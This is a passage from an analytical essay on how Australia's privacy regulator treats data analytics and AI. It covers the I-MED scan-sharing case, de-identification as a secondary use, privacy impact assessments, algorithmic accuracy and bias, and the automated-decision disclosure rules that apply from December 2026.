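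This is fairly weak evidence for such a large dataset. The OAIC didn't open a formal investigation or compel anyone to produce documents, and its report doesn't describe any attempt to re-identify patients like the one the Melbourne researchers made. The technical steps deal with text and data fields, and the OAIC doesn't discuss whether the image of a person's body could itself identify them. In I-MED's favour, the data went to one company under contract, whereas anyone could download the Medicare records, and that difference matters a great deal under the OAIC's test.

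The OAIC calls the case an example of good privacy practice, but says it isn't endorsing I-MED's acts or practices or assuring anyone that the company complies with the APPs more broadly. The OAIC can still open an investigation. InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* overstates the result by reporting that the inquiry had "cleared the company of wrongdoing". It also reports that I-MED has since begun asking for permission to use scans to train AI.

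### Whether de-identifying is itself a use

The OAIC's 2024 guide for developers includes two rules that make it harder to avoid the Privacy Act by de-identifying data. De-identifying personal information is itself a use for a secondary purpose, so it needs its own justification under APP 6. A developer that collects information about identifiable people in order to de-identify it is still collecting personal information, so it must follow the collection rules.

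Neither rule is in the 2018 Guide, where the OAIC doesn't discuss what entitles an organisation to de-identify its data. In the companion guide, the OAIC answers that question differently, calling de-identification a "normal business practice" that is generally incidental to the primary purpose. If that is right, an organisation would hardly need an exception to APP 6.

The two positions are compatible in ordinary cases. In 2024 the OAIC listed a "well understood internal business practice" among the factors that affect what people reasonably expect. A company that removes customers' names from its sales records before planning next year's stock would probably pass the reasonable expectations test. It is harder to justify de-identifying data as the first step towards a product that customers never expected.

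In the I-MED report, the OAIC notes that a secondary use of health information must be directly related to the primary purpose, but then considers only whether the data Annalise.ai received was personal information. Before sharing anything, I-MED had processed millions of identified records to prepare them for AI training, which was a use under the 2024 rule. I-MED could argue that patients expect clinics to de-identify records, and that software for reading scans is closely associated with diagnosis. But it hadn't told the patients, and the data was for a separate venture. The OAIC should have decided whether APP 6 permitted this use, because the answer determines whether a company can avoid APP 6 just by de-identifying data before sharing it.

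Under the rule on collection, it matters whether data is de-identified before or after it is shared. I-MED de-identified the data before sharing it, so on the OAIC's findings Annalise.ai collected no personal information apart from what was left in by mistake. If Annalise.ai had received the original scans and de-identified them itself, it would have collected health information and needed consent or an exception.

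The OAIC doesn't apply its rule on use consistently even within the 2024 guide. In its example of the social media company with posts going back to 2010, it suggests de-identifying the posts if APP 6 doesn't permit training on them, without mentioning that de-identifying them would also be a secondary use. Posts are also difficult to de-identify. The OAIC cites research showing that automated cleaning can remove well-defined identifiers, such as certain government numbers, but may miss messages that reveal sensitive things in ordinary language.

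The store chain would have to justify de-identifying its members' records to build a product for other retailers. It would also have to remove enough detail from years of purchases and movements that a few known shopping trips could no longer identify one person.

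## Privacy impact assessments and checks on algorithms

The store chain would have to settle these questions before it used the records, and the OAIC recommends doing so through a privacy impact assessment (PIA). In a PIA, the organisation describes how a project will handle personal information, works out how the project will affect people's privacy, and recommends ways to manage, reduce or remove those effects.

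### More than a compliance check

PIAs support privacy by design, in which an organisation builds privacy into a project from the start instead of fixing problems once they appear. Leaving location data out of a model at the planning stage, for example, is easier than removing it from a finished product. Privacy by design also includes choosing default settings that protect privacy and keeping data secure from collection to destruction.

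A simple project may need only a short PIA. To judge how risky a project is, the OAIC suggests three questions:

- Does it involve any new or changed ways of handling personal information?
- Is it likely to have a significant impact on individuals?
- Are people likely to see it as intrusive or "creepy"?

Because the third question is about perception, a lawful project can still count as risky.

The OAIC also wants a PIA to consider whether the community will accept the planned uses, and whether the project's aims justify its effect on privacy. The second question, about proportionality, matters most when people have no real choice about handing over their information, for example when they need a government payment, because even a clear notice then gives them little protection.

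The OAIC suggests that organisations find out what the community will accept by consulting people before launch, following news about privacy incidents, and using an ethics committee. Consultation is probably the most useful, because news reports mostly show what angered people about other organisations' projects. The OAIC doesn't specify how bad a PIA's findings must be before an organisation should drop a project, and the organisation that wants the project usually makes that decision itself.

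### Starting before the purpose is clear

Analysts often begin a large project without knowing what they will find or which data they will use. The OAIC calls this the "discovery phase" and admits that it makes PIAs harder, since nobody can fully assess a use that nobody has thought of yet. Its advice has four steps:

1. Start the PIA anyway. Describe the project's aims and, where possible, how information is expected to flow.
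2. If the purpose is still unclear, consider de-identifying the datasets and exploring those.
3. When an interesting correlation appears, define the aims of any further processing before handling personal information.
4. Keep revising the PIA as new risks emerge, and check that the safeguards work.

The third step is the most valuable because it makes the organisation stop between finding a pattern and applying it to people. But by then the organisation has spent money and found something it wants to use, so its staff may be reluctant to decide against using it. The second step is harder than it sounds because detailed records are difficult to de-identify and, under the OAIC's 2024 rule, de-identifying them is itself a use of the data that must be justified. The fourth step guards against relying on an earlier review that no longer applies, as the Department of Health did before the Medicare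 release.

The OAIC illustrates a privacy impact assessment (PIA) with the example of an insurance company that wants to look for unknown correlations in its data. The company can't foresee all the effects on privacy, but its analyst expects to find a link between customers' risk behaviour and their premiums. The analyst uses the PIA to explain what new information the work may generate and how the company will obtain and manage the data. As a result, the company adopts de-identification and internal security measures, and updates its notices so that customers can choose which uses they allow.

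The example doesn't cover the hardest decision, which is whether to charge a particular customer more. To do that, the insurer has to apply the correlation to that customer's own record, which creates new personal information. A revised PIA should assess whether the insurer needs that information, whether customers would expect this use, and whether the higher premium is fair.

### Harms that a compliance check would miss

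The OAIC's other main example raises questions of fairness more directly. A government department and a university are considering a tool that would predict a newborn baby's later health and education from data on the parents' demographics and socio-economic status. The department carries out a comprehensive PIA and an ethical review, and consults the people and groups concerned. It identifies several risks:

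- People may stigmatise families with high scores.
- The tool may produce false positives and false negatives.
- Nobody has settled what agencies must do about a high score.
- Families may deal differently with services and government agencies.

The department then considers whether the possible harm is proportionate to its policy objective, and looks for other ways to reduce it.

A check against the APPs could miss most of this, because the department might be legally allowed to use every record, and might keep them all secure, but still give parents a reason to avoid a clinic.

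False positives are a particular problem when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 babies will later have serious difficulties, and that the tool flags 80% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It would correctly flag 40 babies and wrongly flag 95, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong. It would also miss ten babies who needed help. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a family is flagged. Offering extra nurse visits to a family that doesn't need them does little harm, but a child protection investigation could do a lot of harm.

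The OAIC describes its examples as illustrative, and neither is evidence that PIAs work. It doesn't report whether the department built the tool or how often PIAs change or stop projects. Good evidence would be hard to get. Careful organisations are probably more likely both to do PIAs and to protect privacy without them, so comparing projects with and without a PIA could make PIAs look more effective than they are. A better study would compare each project's plans before and after its PIA, but companies have little reason to publish either version.

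### Accuracy and bias

Under APP 10, an organisation that collects personal information must take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate, current and complete. When the organisation uses or discloses the information, it must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is relevant to the purpose. Since the OAIC treats creating personal information as collecting it, these duties cover scores and predictions as well as the data used to produce them.

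The OAIC warns that algorithms may produce discriminatory, erroneous or unjustified results. It suggests regularly auditing algorithms for such results and checking how suppliers keep their data accurate. These are examples of reasonable steps, so a company may choose others, but it can't just assume that its algorithm works. The OAIC advises more rigorous checks where the results are used in decisions about people. For example, it says that a recruitment company that automates part of its hiring should make sure its inferences about candidates are accurate.

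Accuracy is harder to define for a prediction. If a lender estimates that a customer has a 20% chance of defaulting and the customer repays the loan, the estimate wasn't necessarily wrong. To test it, the lender has to check whether about a fifth of all customers with the same estimate defaulted. An individual customer can't do this, so the organisation's own reviews are especially important.

A model can also be biased when all its data is correct. For example, a hiring program might accurately record that an applicant spent two years out of work and mark the applicant down for it, which could disadvantage women who took time off to raise children. The applicant could argue under APP 10, which deals with the quality of information, that the gap was irrelevant to the job, but anti-discrimination law is a more direct way to challenge the result. The OAIC's advice to look for bias is sensible,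 but it probably goes further than APP 10 does.

The OAIC asks organisations to be as transparent as possible about the purpose of their algorithms, partly so that people can understand why an organisation made a decision about them. Privacy policies don't need to cover technical details, and the OAIC suggests that organisations may do better to describe commercially sensitive techniques in an internal document. But knowing an algorithm's purpose doesn't do much to explain a particular decision. A rejected applicant who learns that an algorithm exists "to find the most suitable candidates" still doesn't know what counted against them.

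The OAIC's 2024 guides on AI are more specific about accuracy. Developers of generative models must take reasonable steps, including using high-quality training data and testing the model, and they may need disclaimers for uses with a high privacy risk. The OAIC also recommends PIAs to developers and to businesses that use commercial AI products. It tells those businesses to check whether a product has been tested for its intended use and how people will oversee it.

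### Who has to carry out a PIA

The OAIC writes in the guide's executive summary that organisations "should consider" privacy impact assessments (PIAs) for analytics projects, but in the main text it writes that some form of PIA "will be necessary" if a project involves personal information. The wording in the executive summary is closer to the law for private organisations.

Federal agencies have a firmer duty, because the Privacy (Australian Government Agencies – Governance) APP Code 2017 requires a PIA for every project with a high privacy risk. A project may be high risk if the agency reasonably considers that it involves new or changed ways of handling personal information that are likely to have a significant impact on people's privacy. This test combines the first two of the Guide's three questions and leaves out the third, whether people would find the project creepy. Agencies must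 also publish a register of their PIAs, so outsiders can at least see which projects had one.

Private organisations have no equivalent duty. The OAIC's *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, part of its general guidelines, lists a commitment to PIAs among the practices an organisation "should consider". Whether a PIA is appropriate depends on the project's size, complexity and scope, and the amount of personal information involved. However, APP 1.2 requires every organisation covered by the Act to take reasonable steps to set up practices, procedures and systems that ensure compliance. A company that skips a PIA doesn't automatically break the law, but if a risky project goes wrong, it may struggle to show that it took those steps.

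In February 2023, the government's review of the Privacy Act proposed that private organisations should also have to conduct PIAs for activities with high privacy risks. The government agreed in principle that September, but Parliament left this requirement out of its 2024 amendments. By September 2026, wider reform had only reached consultation on a draft bill.

The bill's fairness test could have a similar effect, because companies would have to do some of the reasoning that the OAIC now recommends for a PIA, even if they called the document something else.

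### Disclosing automated decisions from 10 December 2026

Parliament did make some transparency about algorithms compulsory in 2024. From 10 December 2026, APPs 1.7 to 1.9 apply when an organisation's use of a computer program meets three conditions:

- The organisation has arranged for the program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests.
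- The program uses personal information about that individual.

The organisation's privacy policy must then disclose the kinds of personal information such programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute substantially and directly. The rules cover decisions that help or harm people, and also cover refusing or failing to decide.

"Computer program" has a broad meaning. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* says the term includes spreadsheets with automated formulas, but using AI to draft an email generally won't trigger the rules. An organisation can't avoid the rules by buying its software from another company. The OAIC generally expects disclosure from the organisation that uses personal information to make the decision.

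A decision's significance can depend on who it affects. The OAIC gives the example of a rideshare company whose program suspends customers' accounts. A suspension may be a minor nuisance for most people, but it could be serious for someone who relies on the service to reach medical appointments.

On 30 September 2026, the OAIC announced guidance on the new rules in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). The hardest question is when a program contributes enough to a decision that a person makes. In its chapter on APP 1, the OAIC lists five factors:

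- how much the person relies on the program's output
- whether the person can override it, and how likely that is
- whether the output advises the person or determines the result
- whether the person can see what the program did and why
- how closely the program is built into the decision-making process

The OAIC explains that "substantially" means a program's output is a key factor in a person's decision. A risk score that a loan officer almost always follows clearly meets this test. The OAIC also includes a scholarship panel that considers a program's ranking but is free to ignore it, which is harder to reconcile with that explanation. This example better fits a lower threshold the OAIC also uses, "real or of substance", which comes from a 1979 case about a different statute. A cautious organisation should disclose any ranking or score that its staff regularly consider.

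The new rules don't ban automated decisions or give people a general right to have a human review them. During the OAIC's consultation on the guidance, People with Disability Australia's *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (2026) recommended never using AI to make decisions without a human in the loop. The OAIC couldn't impose that through guidance because the Act contains no such rule.

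The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), the issues paper for that consultation, acknowledges that the obligation also gives people no right to contest a decision or request information about it, and doesn't require organisations to notify them. It contrasts this with a Western Australian law that took effect on 1 July 2026. Bodies covered by that law must notify people about significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use the automation, and let people ask for human intervention.

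The OAIC tells organisations to frame their disclosures so that people can challenge a decision, but people need another law or code to challenge it. For example, they can use administrative law against government decisions or complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission about discrimination.

The new rules differ from the Guide's voluntary advice in several ways:

| Subject | The Guide's advice (2018) | APPs 1.7 to 1.9 |
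|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy | Include general information about analytics | Disclose the kinds of significant decisions that programs make or substantially contribute to |
| Data behind decisions | No specific advice to list the data used for each kind of decision | Disclose the kinds of personal information that the programs use |
| Human involvement | No advice to disclose it | Distinguish decisions that programs make alone from those that they help people make |
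| Purpose of algorithms | Be as transparent as possible | No separate duty to explain it |
| Technical details | Not needed in the privacy policy | Not required |
| PIAs and reviews for bias | Recommended | Not required |

Compulsory disclosure doesn't guarantee that people will learn much. Freedom of information law already requires federal agencies to publish information about how they make decisions. In October 2025, the OAIC checked the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Four (17%) disclosed using automation in decision-making, and another two (9%) probably used it without disclosing it. Most of the agencies that the OAIC could identify as likely users therefore did disclose it. The bigger problem is that even the regulator couldn't tell from public sources whether the other 17 (74%) used automation.

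The insurer in the Guide's example would probably have to disclose that a program uses data about customers' behaviour to help set premiums. A customer whose premium went up still wouldn't learn which behaviour had raised it, and the insurer wouldn't have to show anyone a privacy impact assessment.
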